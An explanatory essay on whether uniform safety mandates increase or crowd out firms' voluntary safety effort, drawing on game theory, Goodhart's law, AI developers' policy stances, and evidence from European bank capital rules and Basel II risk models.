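# Do uniform mandates make firms more willing to adopt costly safety practices?

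## Why a rule for everyone might raise or lower voluntary safety effort

Governments make firms take precautions that some would not take by choice. Banks must hold capital against losses, large chemical plants must plan for accidents, and carmakers must keep exhaust emissions under a limit. A uniform mandate applies the same requirement to every firm in a defined group, and the lowest level of safety it allows is the minimum standard. Economists call doing more than the standard requires over-compliance. A mandate may increase this extra effort (crowding in), or it may lead firms to drop effort they would otherwise have made (crowding out).

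Firms often say they would spend more on safety if their rivals had to spend it too. The classic version of this argument comes from ice hockey. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins took a stick to the head in 1969, *Newsweek* reported that players would not choose individually to wear helmets because they were vain, they feared ridicule, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, a 1973 paper by the economist Thomas Schelling, starts from that report. According to a 2005 Taipei Times column on Schelling, players who skate without helmets nearly always vote for a helmet rule when the ballot is secret.

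AI companies now make the same argument. When Anthropic, the developer of Claude, endorsed SB 53, a California transparency bill for the largest AI developers, it warned that without the law companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". A California State Senate press release similarly described the bill as turning voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field".

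Anthropic has since built the same condition into its own rules. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to limit catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that Anthropic will keep certain safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, but only recommends other steps for the whole industry, including some it had committed to unilaterally in the old version. This is fairly concrete evidence that one firm's safety effort depends on its rivals', but it doesn't show what the firm would do if a law bound them all.

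People use "more safety" to mean spending to comply with a rule, spending beyond what the rule requires, or fewer injuries. A factory that buys an alarm because a rule requires it has spent money to comply. If it also retrains the night shift, which no rule requires, it has spent beyond the requirement. Injuries may still not fall, for example if someone has unplugged the alarm. Advocates tend to treat "We would pay if they had to" as proof of all three outcomes, but the statement is only about spending to comply.

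### Two firms and two practices

Suppose firms A and B can each adopt a safety practice at a cost of 3. Every adoption brings a benefit of 2 to both firms, because outsiders judge the industry as a whole. That assumption is realistic enough in some industries. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, describes a shared reputation among chemical firms, whose shares fell together after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal. The payoffs, with A's first, are these:

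| | B adopts | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a safety practice costs the firm that adopts it 3 and brings a benefit of 2 to each of two firms, A and B. If only A adopts, A loses 1 and B gains 2. Each firm is better off by 1 if it doesn't adopt, whatever the other does, so neither adopts and both earn 0. A law that makes both adopt costs each firm 3 and brings each 4, leaving both better off by 1. With *n* firms, where each adopter pays *c* and brings every firm a benefit of *b*, no firm adopts voluntarily when *c* is greater than *b*, but all of them gain from a mandate as long as *c* is less than *nb*.

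So firms can be sincere when they ask for a rule. But nothing in this example gives either firm a reason to exceed the rule once it is in force. Schelling's helmet is either on or off, while most safety work comes in degrees. Before any penalty, A would still gain 1 by quietly skipping the practice while B complies. Unless the expected penalty is larger than that gain, A may settle for symbolic compliance, adopting the documents and titles the rule requires without changing its practice.

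Now suppose there is a second practice, unrelated to the first, that only A knows how to carry out. It costs 1, and customers pay a premium of 2 for it as long as they can tell that A is the safer firm. A adopts it voluntarily and makes a profit of 1. Then a mandate requires the first practice. Both firms publish the same certificate, buyers conclude that both are safe, and the premium disappears. The second practice now costs 1 and earns nothing, so A drops it.

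Total safety spending rose from 1 to 6, while voluntary spending fell from 1 to 0. A earns 1 both before and after the law, so the whole gain went to B, the laggard. Whether the public is safer depends on which practice prevented more harm, and the firms' accounts don't show that.

In the same example, the law can instead raise voluntary effort if buyers could not tell A from B beforehand and it makes both firms publish comparable results. A can then earn the premium for the first time, so it takes up the second practice. This is plausible because, as Lenox argues, outsiders can make little use of one firm's detailed safety data when its competitors publish none, and activists may even target the firm that disclosed. The effect of a rule therefore depends heavily on whether it makes differences between firms easier or harder to see.

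### Standards that push the leaders up

The economic theory of minimum standards began with markets where buyers cannot judge quality. Leland showed in 1979 that quality tends to deteriorate in such markets because careful sellers cannot charge enough to cover the cost of their care, and that a minimum standard improves welfare in some but not all cases. He also found that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that such markets can decline but found that a minimum standard may or may not be worth having. Both studied the overall quality of the market's output. Leland did not show that standards spur the best firms to pull further ahead, though people sometimes cite him for that idea.

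*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) shows how a mandate can increase voluntary investment in quality even when firms are not altruistic. In the model, firms pay a fixed cost for quality and then compete on price. Before the rule, the difference in quality between a high-quality seller and a low-quality seller softens price competition. The rule forces the low-quality seller to improve, which makes the two products more alike and price competition more intense. The high-quality seller then raises its own quality to escape some of that competition, although it already met the standard.

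In Ronnen's model, a minimum quality standard limits how far apart the firms can be in quality, so the leading firm raises its quality even as its lead shrinks. Quality-adjusted prices fall and every consumer gains. Ronnen adds that the case for a standard is stronger still for safety products, where one buyer's choice also protects other people.

The sign of the effect depends on the number of firms and how they compete, which a regulator may not know. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, changed one assumption, having firms compete on quantity instead of price, and found that a mildly restrictive standard always lowers total welfare. Pezzino modeled three firms in a similar setting and found that a standard raised average quality, unlike in earlier work on price competition among more than two firms, but still lowered welfare when all the firms were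 domestic.

Ronnen's mechanism also requires customers who notice quality and pay for it. A car buyer may pay for better brakes, but hardly any buyer pays extra so that people downwind of a factory breathe cleaner air. For that kind of safety, the leader has no product difference to defend.

### Effort made to keep the law away

Firms make some voluntary effort in order to prevent a law that does not yet exist. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assume that campaigning for regulation is costly. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign would cost consumers 5 and the resulting law would be worth 8 to them, so they campaign. If firms first make a voluntary cut worth 4 to consumers, the law would add only 4 more, which is less than the cost of the campaign, and consumers don't campaign. The firms have avoided a strict law by making a smaller cut voluntarily.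 Maxwell and colleagues tested this idea on data about toxic chemical releases, using membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut releases more where the threat had grown. They also set out conditions under which such a bargain leaves everyone better off.

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled the same bargain from the regulator's side. With a single firm, there is always a voluntary agreement that suits both parties, and the firm generally removes more pollution when legislators are more likely to act if talks fail. With many firms, agreement is less likely because each hopes the others will cut pollution instead. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that under an explicit threat of an emissions tax, some group of firms still has reason to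 volunteer even though the rest free-ride.

If firms volunteer safety effort to head off regulation, a mandate removes that reason. Voluntary effort on the matters the law covers should then fall, at least above the new minimum. The effect on related matters is less clear, because legislators who have passed one law can pass a stricter one, and firms may take that threat more seriously than before.

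*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam 2008) lists the explanations economists have offered for over-compliance: pleasing green customers, avoiding liability and boycotts, earning lighter inspection, and provoking tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. A firm that already follows a practice pays almost nothing extra when the practice becomes law, while its competitors pay in full. Such a firm will ask for a level playing field whether or not it intends to do more afterwards. Support for a mandate is therefore weak evidence that a firm is willing to exceed it, though the request may be honest and the rule a good one.

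### Effort that follows the measure

A mandate has to specify something an inspector can check, but much of what makes a firm safe is hard to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when someone has several tasks and only some can be measured. They wrote about employers and workers, but the logic also applies to regulators and firms.

Let *t*₁ be the hours spent on a task an outsider can measure and *t*₂ the hours on one nobody can. Each hour earns *a*₁ or *a*₂, and the cost *C* depends only on the total. The worker chooses hours to maximise

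*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

An extra hour of work is equally burdensome on any task, so workers spend it where it earns more. Raising the reward for a measured task therefore draws hours away from an unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is pay for teachers based on pupils' test scores, which critics expected to crowd out the teaching of curiosity and creative thinking. They conclude that a flat wage can be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well, because people on a flat wage will still give some attention to every task. By the same reasoning, a strict rule on the parts of safety that regulators can check can do worse than no rule if the parts they can't check matter enough.

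How much required work displaces voluntary work depends on whether both draw on the same hours. If a firm has twelve safety engineers and can't hire more this year, each form they fill in takes time from other work. The effect is weaker if the firm can hire, and it can even reverse if the required work makes the voluntary work cheaper, as when a compulsory hazard survey turns up a fault that costs little to fix. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. A firm with a separate compliance department has done roughly that, so its engineers' voluntary work may be unaffected.

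In this model the measured work at least gets done. Goodhart's law describes a worse case, in which the measure itself stops being informative. *Goodhart's law* (2018), by the British economist Charles Goodhart, recounts how the idea arose. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by whichever measure of the money supply had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked at a conference, as a humorous aside, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

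Goodhart argues that people whose conduct is under control have a reason to change it to hit the target. A firm is gaming when it improves the measured result without improving the safety behind it. Goodhart adds, though the popular version omits this, that the authorities want to show that their targets are being met and so may ignore manipulation they notice. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a measure can fail, some of which involve no bad faith. A factory with few reported accidents is usually well run, but reducing the number of reports does not make a factory well run, even if its managers sincerely believe it will.

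### Why over-compliance is hard to measure

All these theories compare what a firm does under a rule with what the same firm would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Researchers usually estimate the rule's effect with a method called difference-in-differences. They compare a group of firms that a new rule covers with a similar group that it does not, before and after the rule takes effect. Suppose average safety spending rises from 10 to 16 in the covered group and from 10 to 13 in the other group. The second group's rise of 3 is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, because of better technology or a good year for profits, for example. Subtracting it from the covered group's rise of 6 gives an estimated effect of 3.

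If the rule required 12, the covered firms are now 4 above the minimum. Without the rule they would have been 1 above it, so a survey would overstate the mandate's effect if it counted all 4.

Comparing the change in effort at covered and uncovered firms shows a mandate's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. A rule that covers everyone leaves no one to compare with, so researchers use firms under a size threshold, or in another state or country, which differ in other ways too. Covered firms may also have raised their effort before the law passed in the hope of preventing it, which makes the change afterwards look too small. Uncovered firms that fear they are next may raise their effort as well, which also makes the mandate's effect look too small.

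The 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency started in 1991, illustrates how hard it is to measure voluntary effort. The agency invited firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Innes and Sam report that between 1990 and 1996 participants cut releases by 59.3 percent and non-participants by 42.9 percent. The difference may not be due to the programme, because firms chose whether to join, and those that joined may have been planning to cut releases anyway. Two of the chemicals also had to be phased out under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, so some of the reduction was compulsory. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether the programme had any effect once they allowed for general trends over time. Innes and Sam, using data on individual firms, concluded that it did reduce pollution,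 and that firms joined partly because they expected lighter inspection.

Even a sound estimate may measure the wrong quantity. Regulators collect data on emissions, accidents and filings far more often than on spending. A plant whose emissions fluctuate will aim below the limit so that one bad week does not put it in breach, and it will appear to over-comply when it is only guarding against a fine. Totals can also hide crowding out. The combined spending of firms A and B rises from 1 to 6 even though A gives up a practice. To detect crowding out, a researcher needs figures for each firm, from before and after the rule, on the practices the rule does not cover.

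## Bank capital requirements: did banks add capital or shrink lending?

Banking has the data needed to test for crowding out, because supervisors set a minimum capital requirement for every bank and track each quarter how far each bank exceeds it. But a bank can widen this margin without becoming safer.

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, mainly money from selling shares and profits it has kept. Shareholders, unlike depositors and bondholders, can't demand their money back, so losses fall on capital first. Capital is a source of funding, not cash set aside in a vault, so a bank with more capital funds a larger share of its loans with its owners' money rather than borrowed money.

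Suppose a bank owns the following:

| Asset | Value | Risk weight | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Business loans | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| Deferred tax assets | 3 | none (subtracted from capital) | – |
| **Total** | **183** | | **120** |

The bank owes 171 to depositors and other lenders, which leaves 12 for the owners. Accountants call this 12 book equity. Regulators count less, because they subtract assets that might be worth little in a crisis. A deferred tax asset, for instance, lets a bank use past losses to reduce its tax on future profits, but a failing bank has no profits to tax. After these subtractions, known as regulatory adjustments, the bank has capital of 9.

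Regulators then multiply each asset by a risk weight, so that a bank needs more capital for a risky loan than for a safe one. Bonds issued by euro-area governments generally have a weight of zero, as the economist Reint Gropp notes in *Higher capital requirements*. The other weights in the table are illustrative, and many large banks calculate their own with internal models, which gives them room to understate risk. The capital ratio is

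(book equity − regulatory adjustments) ÷ risk-weighted assets = (12 − 3) ÷ 120 = 7.5 percent.

Now the minimum rises to 9 percent. The bank can sell 1.8 of new shares and hold the money as cash, which raises its capital from 9 to 10.8 and its ratio to 9 percent. Or it can let 20 of business loans run off and buy government bonds with the proceeds, which reaches the same ratio by cutting risk-weighted assets from 120 to 100. Selling shares gives the bank more capital to absorb losses. Cutting loans leaves its capital unchanged but puts less at risk, and some businesses lose their lender.

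### The 2011 capital exercise

In October 2011, when investors doubted that European banks could survive losses on government debt, the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's bank regulator, announced a "capital exercise". It told 61 banks to reach a 9 percent ratio of core tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, by the end of June 2012. The earlier minimum was 5 percent. The measure was formally a recommendation, but Bostandzic, Irresberger and colleagues (2022), in *Do Capital Requirements Make Banks Safer?*, point out that EU law obliged national supervisors to make every effort to comply with it.

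In each country, the EBA selected banks from largest to smallest until it had covered at least half of the national banking sector. A bank could therefore be included in the exercise in one country while a bank of the same size was excluded in another. This gave researchers a comparison group, which they would not have had if the rule had applied to every bank.

Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2016; journal version 2019) used this overlap in *Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements*. In one version of their design, they matched each covered bank with the four uncovered banks most similar in size, capital ratio, funding, lending, income and profit. In another, they compared only the banks nearest the cut-off in each country, the two smallest covered and the two largest uncovered.

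Covered banks raised their capital ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than uncovered banks did. Both groups increased their core tier 1 capital by 19 percent, so the difference came entirely from the ratio's denominator, risk-weighted assets. Covered banks cut these by 16 percentage points relative to uncovered banks, mainly by reducing their exposure to companies and households.

Lending might have fallen because companies wanted fewer loans. A firm's lower demand can't explain why one of its lenders cuts back more than another, so the study compared covered and uncovered banks that lent to the same firms through syndicated loans, which several banks make together. Covered banks cut their supply of these loans by 17 percentage points relative to uncovered banks.

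The borrowers bore part of the cost. According to Mosk's summary of the paper, the assets of firms that had relied heavily on covered banks grew 4 percentage points less than other firms', investment 6 points less and sales 5 points less. Unlisted companies, which have fewer other places to borrow, accounted for the result.

The regulator's account was more favorable. The EBA's *Final report on the implementation of Capital Plans* (2012) covers the 27 banks that started with a combined shortfall of €76 billion and carried out plans to close it. By the EBA's count, they improved their capital position by €115.7 billion, 72 percent of it through capital measures and 28 percent through lower risk-weighted assets. Measures that reduced lending came to only 0.87 percent of risk-weighted assets. These figures don't show what the banks would have done without the requirement. The EBA also counted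 €25.5 billion of "other mitigating measures" as capital, which included smaller regulatory adjustments.

Debt overhang is one explanation for why a bank would rather shrink than sell shares. When a heavily indebted bank raises equity, much of the benefit goes to its existing creditors, whose claims become safer, while the shareholders pay. In support of this, Gropp and colleagues found that covered banks with more subordinated debt (debt repaid only after a bank's other debts) were more likely to shrink their assets. The short deadline probably mattered too. Gropp and colleagues suggest that regulators should tell banks how much new capital to raise, as US authorities did in their 2009 stress test, instead of setting a capital ratio.

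The exercise is an imperfect test of the claim that firms would pay if their rivals had to, because up to half of each national market was exempt and covered banks still competed with those exempt banks. But most of a covered bank's largest domestic rivals faced the same 9 percent requirement, and the covered banks as a group didn't add more capital than the exempt ones.

### Capital that existed on paper

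*Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (2023), by Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, breaks down the equal 19 percent rise in capital using a sample of 48 covered and 143 uncovered banks. From 2010 to 2012, the regulatory capital of the two groups in this sample grew at nearly the same rate, 16.2 and 16.5 percent. But book equity grew by 16.4 percent at uncovered banks and only 6.1 percent at covered ones. The covered banks made up the difference by reducing their regulatory adjustments by 23.1 percent.

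Suppose the government converts 1.8 of the small bank's deferred tax assets, in the example above, into tax credits that the state guarantees. Regulators no longer subtract that 1.8, so adjustments fall from 3 to 1.2, capital rises to 10.8 and the ratio reaches 9 percent. The shareholders have put in no new money and the bank has kept all its loans.

Italy passed a law of this kind in December 2011 and guaranteed about 60 percent of its covered banks' deferred tax assets. Italian banks outside the exercise could also use the law but did so less. In Portugal and Italy, the state also underwrote hybrid securities, instruments partway between debt and shares, which counted as regulatory capital but not as book equity. Both measures gave the banks some real support, but taxpayers took on the risk.

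The average covered bank's capital ratio rose by about 2 percentage points, from 9.86 to 11.88 percent. Smaller adjustments contributed 0.8 of a point, and higher book equity and lower risk-weighted assets contributed about 0.6 each. When the researchers recalculated the ratio with book equity as the numerator, covered banks showed no significant improvement over the control group.

The book equity figures show no visible extra equity from the rule. Uncovered banks added more real equity than covered banks, but this doesn't establish that the rule crowded out equity. Covered banks were on average about 18 times larger, and the researchers think uncovered banks were rebuilding their equity because of the debt crisis.

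Leniency varied widely between countries. Gropp and colleagues found the largest reductions in adjustments in Portugal and Italy. Once they separated out those two countries and allowed for differences between banks, the average effect elsewhere was no longer statistically significant, although weakly capitalised banks across Europe still cut their adjustments more. Reductions were also larger where supervisors had more discretionary power and where banks expected to tighten credit, which suggests that authorities were trying to protect domestic lending. They found no sign that elections or the influence of the biggest domestic bank mattered. They treat these explanations as suggestive because they had only 18 countries to compare.

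The 9 percent requirement was the same for every covered bank, but national authorities decided what counted towards it. Banks with strict supervisors therefore paid more to meet it, so the uniform requirement did not put all banks on a level playing field.

There is little sign that the covered banks became safer. The price of insuring their debt against default, which reflects how risky investors think a bank is, didn't change relative to other banks, though the researchers had that price for only 11 uncovered banks. An accounting measure of distance from insolvency got worse at the weaker covered banks. Bostandzic and colleagues tested a wider set of measures, and only the ones regulators use improved. Several others got worse, including the volatility-based estimate of how much a bank could lose on its shares. They trace the deterioration to a fall in the banks' market value, which fits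 lower profits better than a loss of faith in government bailouts.

### Slower rules and riskier loans

A sudden deadline may have led banks to shrink lending instead of adding capital. Dautović (2019), in *Has regulatory capital made banks safer?*, studied extra capital requirements that EU countries phased in from 2014 for banks whose failure would endanger the wider system. Countries introduced the requirements at different times, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison across 205 banks. A rise of one percentage point in the requirement increased a bank's highest-quality capital by 13 percent on average, with no sign that banks sold assets to meet it.

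For a bank with a 10 percent ratio, 13 percent more capital would by itself add 1.3 points, more than the requirement added. That alone would be crowding in, but the same banks also moved into riskier assets, raising their average risk weight by 6.1 percentage points. If a bank's average weight was 50 percent and its total assets stayed the same, this would increase its risk-weighted assets by about 12 percent and use up nearly all the new capital. Dautović found no statistically significant effect on the banks' probability of default. The phased-in rule did get banks to add capital, but they appear to have offset the safety benefit by taking more risk.

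The response was strongest, at 17.7 percent, among banks less than two points above their minimum. These banks were most at risk of a breach, so they seem to have acted more out of obligation than willingness.

### What happens to the margin above the minimum

Nearly all banks hold more capital than the law requires. This extra capital, called a management buffer, is the closest thing in banking to voluntary safety effort. *Banks' regulatory risk tolerance* (Juselius, Ponte Marques and Tarashev, 2025) describes how banks weigh two risks and costs in choosing its size. Capital costs more than other funding, but a bank that falls below its requirement faces penalties from supervisors and pressure from the market. After the 2008 crisis, banks whose capital fluctuated more kept larger buffers, much as a factory with unsteady emissions aims further below its limit.

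A bank's response to a higher requirement can indicate why it holds more capital than the minimum. Suppose a bank holds 13 percent when the requirement is 10 percent, and the requirement rises to 11 percent. If the bank keeps its margin purely as insurance against a breach, it will raise its capital to 14 percent to restore the 3-point margin. If it had chosen 13 percent for its own reasons, it will stay there and let the margin shrink to 2 points. Only an increase beyond 14 percent would show that the rule had made the bank more willing to exceed the minimum.

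Albertazzi, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of capital requirements on bank capital*, found that euro area banks offset about half of a higher requirement by reducing the capital they held voluntarily above the requirement, instead of raising new equity. European authorities score each bank on its importance to the financial system, and the score determines whether the bank must hold extra capital and roughly how much. Two banks with almost the same score can therefore face different requirements only because they fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. The study compares such banks, a method called regression discontinuity.

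An earlier version of the study (Ponte Marques, Albertazzi and colleagues, 2023) used data on almost 340 banks from 2015 to 2018. It found that margins shrank when a bank landed in a slightly higher band of requirement, but that banks did not draw on their margins merely because they had received the extra requirement. The one-half figure may therefore depend on the size of the increase. That version also measured margins only one quarter later, so some banks may not have had time to rebuild them.

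In a 2014 Bank of England working paper, Bridges and colleagues found that when capital requirements rose, British banks cut the growth of their lending in the following year and gradually restored their previous margins of capital above the requirement. But supervisors set those requirements bank by bank, so the study is limited evidence of how banks behave when their competitors face the same increase.

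Over a longer period, and under an industry-wide rule, banks did not fully restore their margin above the requirement. Juselius and colleagues compared 17 US and 17 euro-area banks before the 2008 crisis and from 2016 to 2024, after the international Basel III rules had raised requirements. Banks' target margin fell by about 2 percentage points on average, and it tended to fall further at banks whose requirements had gone up more. Capital ratios still rose, but by a quarter less than they would have if banks had kept their old targets.

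Some of that fall is a reasonable response to milder penalties. Before the crisis, a bank could lose its licence over even a small breach. Under Basel III, a bank that slips a little below its full requirement first uses up official buffers, and usually faces limits on dividends and closer supervision. It therefore needs a smaller voluntary margin. Part of the old margin had also become compulsory, and the banks' total capital was higher than before.

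None of these studies found that banks widened their margins above the minimum because everyone's minimum had gone up. They found that a binding rule can leave banks with more capital than they would have chosen, even after the offset. That is a good reason to have such a rule, but it does not mean the rule makes banks more willing to hold capital.

Albertazzi and colleagues found the offset largest at banks with weak balance sheets, especially those with many loans in default. Such banks have trouble selling shares, so some may be unable rather than unwilling to add capital. Even so, the banks most likely to take losses are left with the thinnest margins above the requirement. Lubberink's *Max Headroom* also found that these margins fell as required capital rose, and that banks with thinner margins reacted more sharply to the share-price crash of March 2020. The link between thin margins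 and sharper reactions is a correlation, and banks' underlying weakness may explain both.

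## Bank risk models and stress tests: firms that measure their own risk

Since 2007 many large banks have estimated the risk of their own assets to determine how much capital they need. Every bank must meet a capital requirement, but these banks need less capital, and so save money, when they report less risk.

Basel I, the international agreement of 1988, gave banks no role in measuring their own risk. It sorted assets into a few groups with fixed risk weights between 0 and 100 percent. Company loans had a weight of 100 percent, so at the minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to any company. A loan to a risky company required no more capital than a loan to a safe one and earned a higher interest rate, so the rule rewarded banks for choosing riskier companies.

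Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks choose between a standard approach and a model-based one. Under the standard approach, company loans mostly kept their risk weight of 100 percent. Under the model-based approach, a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and the regulators' formula turns that estimate into a risk weight. Banks that choose the advanced version of this approach also estimate how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted.

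Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. Loan officers could override a model's estimate, but if they did so often, the regulator might ask for a new model. The models were expensive to build, so regulators set the formula to produce slightly lower capital requirements, on average, than the standard approach.

### Two estimates for the same borrower

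Germany's rollout of Basel II let researchers check banks' estimates against each other. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig 2021, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022) uses the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, only 45 applied to use models, but they made about half of the loans.

Supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, and each bank had up to five years to move its portfolios to the model-based approach. During that period, a bank had some company loans under this approach and others under the standard one. It estimated the probability of default for all of them, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only in the approved portfolios.

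Behn and colleagues compared different banks' estimates for the same company in the same year, where one of these banks held its loan in an approved portfolio and another held its loan in a portfolio still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the same quantity, because a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them. The comparison allowed for some banks being more optimistic than others.

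Banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 percent lower where they were used to set capital requirements. The median estimate was a 0.38 percent chance of default, which meant a bank needed 5.19 of capital for every 100 of unsecured lending. Correcting an understatement of 22 to 29 percent would raise the capital needed to between 5.85 and 6.09.

Banks and supervisors chose to begin the approval process with the portfolios that had the best data and the best-performing models, which should have made the approved estimates more accurate. The approved models did distinguish better between borrowers who would default and those who would not. But a model can rank borrowers correctly and still underestimate the risk of all of them, and capital requirements depend on the estimated level of risk.

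The shortfall is larger when the estimates are set against what borrowers went on to do. In the approved portfolios, banks estimated an average default rate of 1.8 percent and 2.6 percent of loans defaulted. In the portfolios still waiting, the same banks estimated 2.6 percent and 2.2 percent defaulted. Behn and colleagues also split the approved loans into four equal groups by the bank's own estimate:

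| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per 100 unsecured, on the bank's estimates | Capital per 100 unsecured, on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, a 76 percent increase in the requirement for the unsecured part of these loans. The safest-looking group accounts for €24.4 billion of that. This rough calculation covers the capital the banks were required to hold, not what they held. The period also included a deep recession, when any estimate based on past data would probably be too low. But the recession also hit the loans still under the standard approach, and the estimates for those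 were about right. The gap between the two kinds of loan also persisted in the recovery.

The banks seem to have known that the loans they reported as safer were riskier than reported, since they charged higher interest on them, 8.8 percent on average against 7.9 percent. The difference held for loans to the same company in the same year. Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 yearly loan records, a small part of the sample. Final losses were also higher in the approved portfolios, by 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points.

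Banks understated default risk most for the safest borrowers. The capital formula is steepest for these borrowers, so lowering a low estimate slightly saves far more capital than lowering a high one by the same amount. For the same company in the same year, banks with less capital gave lower estimates, as did banks that earned more of their income from lending. Among the best-capitalised banks, those with ratios above 16.7 percent, the pattern reversed and the estimates tended to be cautious. The larger of the 45 banks understated default risk less, perhaps because they had other ways to lower their capital requirements.

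### New loans, old estimates

A bank that wanted to cut its capital requirement could have lowered its risk estimates for existing borrowers on the day supervisors approved its model, though they would probably have noticed. Behn and colleagues looked for such a change and found no significant one.

The estimates became less accurate on new loans instead. Under the model-based approach, banks underestimated defaults by more on loans made in the 12 months after the reform than on loans made in the 12 months before. The gap was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Loans under the standard approach showed no such difference, so a general decline in the quality of lending is unlikely to be the cause.

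Banks couldn't change an approved model without permission, but their staff still chose some of its inputs. For example, a model may use a loan officer's judgement of how good a company's managers are. An officer who has heard that the finance director is about to resign can mark the company down or ignore the rumour, and after 2007 ignoring it reduced the capital the bank had to hold. Behn and colleagues think something like this happened and cite Goodhart's law, but they don't accuse the banks of fraud.

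They also consider several explanations that involve less intent:

- **The lowest estimate wins the loan.** Suppose three banks put a company's chance of default at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 percent. The most optimistic bank can offer the best terms, so it makes the loan, and the register records only 0.3. Nobody has shaded a figure, but the recorded estimates are too low on average. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this, though it doesn't easily explain why banks charged more on these loans.
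- **Rigid models.** Banks had to stick to the models that supervisors had approved, while they could change interest rates freely as news came in. If rigidity were the problem, banks with more discretion should have done better. Loans under the advanced version, which gives banks more discretion, had lower risk weights and higher losses, although the sample was too small for a firm statistical test.
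- **Loans that fail together.** A bank may charge more for loans that tend to default at the same time, even if each is no riskier alone. Such loans should default less than others in good years and more in bad ones. The model-based loans defaulted more in both.
- **Picking the optimistic portfolios first.** Banks may have lobbied for early approval where their models were too rosy. But then old loans should have been as far out as new ones.

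It is also unclear why supervisors missed this. They may have been too close to the banks or overloaded, and the data fit both explanations. Supervisors examined hundreds of models one at a time and could not see the interest rates. They may also have tolerated low estimates to encourage lending, but senior officials later complained publicly about the models' flaws, which makes this less likely.

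A single portfolio gives a supervisor little evidence about whether a bank's risk estimates are accurate. In the group of borrowers that looked safest, banks estimated a default rate of 0.06 percent, but the actual rate was 0.53 percent. If defaults are independent, a portfolio of 100 of these borrowers has a 59 percent chance of no defaults in a given year even at the higher rate, so a year without defaults would barely help a supervisor tell which rate is right.

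The reform also left competitors on unequal terms. Only the largest banks could afford the models, and they increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that stayed with the standard approach.

### Coarse rules against refined ones

There is a good case for making capital requirements depend on estimated risk, because a flat charge penalises safe lending. Behn and colleagues found that banks using their own risk models expanded lending most to companies with low estimated risk, as regulators had intended. They make no claim about whether the reform did more harm than good, since cheaper credit and a better match between capital and risk might outweigh the underreporting.

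The case against is about enforcement. The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argued in 2001 that a coarse rule can beat a refined one when the refined one is hard to enforce. Suppose a bank has two loans of 100. The safe one ought to have 4 of capital behind it and the risky one 12. Here is what different rules would require:

| | Safe loan | Risky loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat charge | 8 | 8 | 16 |
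| Refined charge, honest estimates | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Refined charge, risky loan reported as safe | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The refined charge is clearly better if banks estimate risk honestly, because it produces the same total capital as the flat charge but requires more for riskier loans. If they don't, it produces half the capital, and the bank has as much reason as before to prefer the risky loan. The flat charge is easier to enforce, because a supervisor only has to check that the loan exists and that the borrower is a company. The choice therefore depends on what supervisors could do about a false estimate and how often they could catch one, which the German evidence suggests they rarely did.

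Banks can game coarse rules too. Under Basel I, they could pick the riskiest borrowers in each risk category, and in the 2011 capital exercise, a simple 9 percent target still left room to argue about what counted as capital. A coarse rule mainly makes such avoidance easier to detect.

The final Basel III package, from 2017, was a compromise. It lets banks keep using their own risk models but sets a minimum for the default estimates and gives banks less freedom in how they produce them. It also adds an "output floor", which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give.

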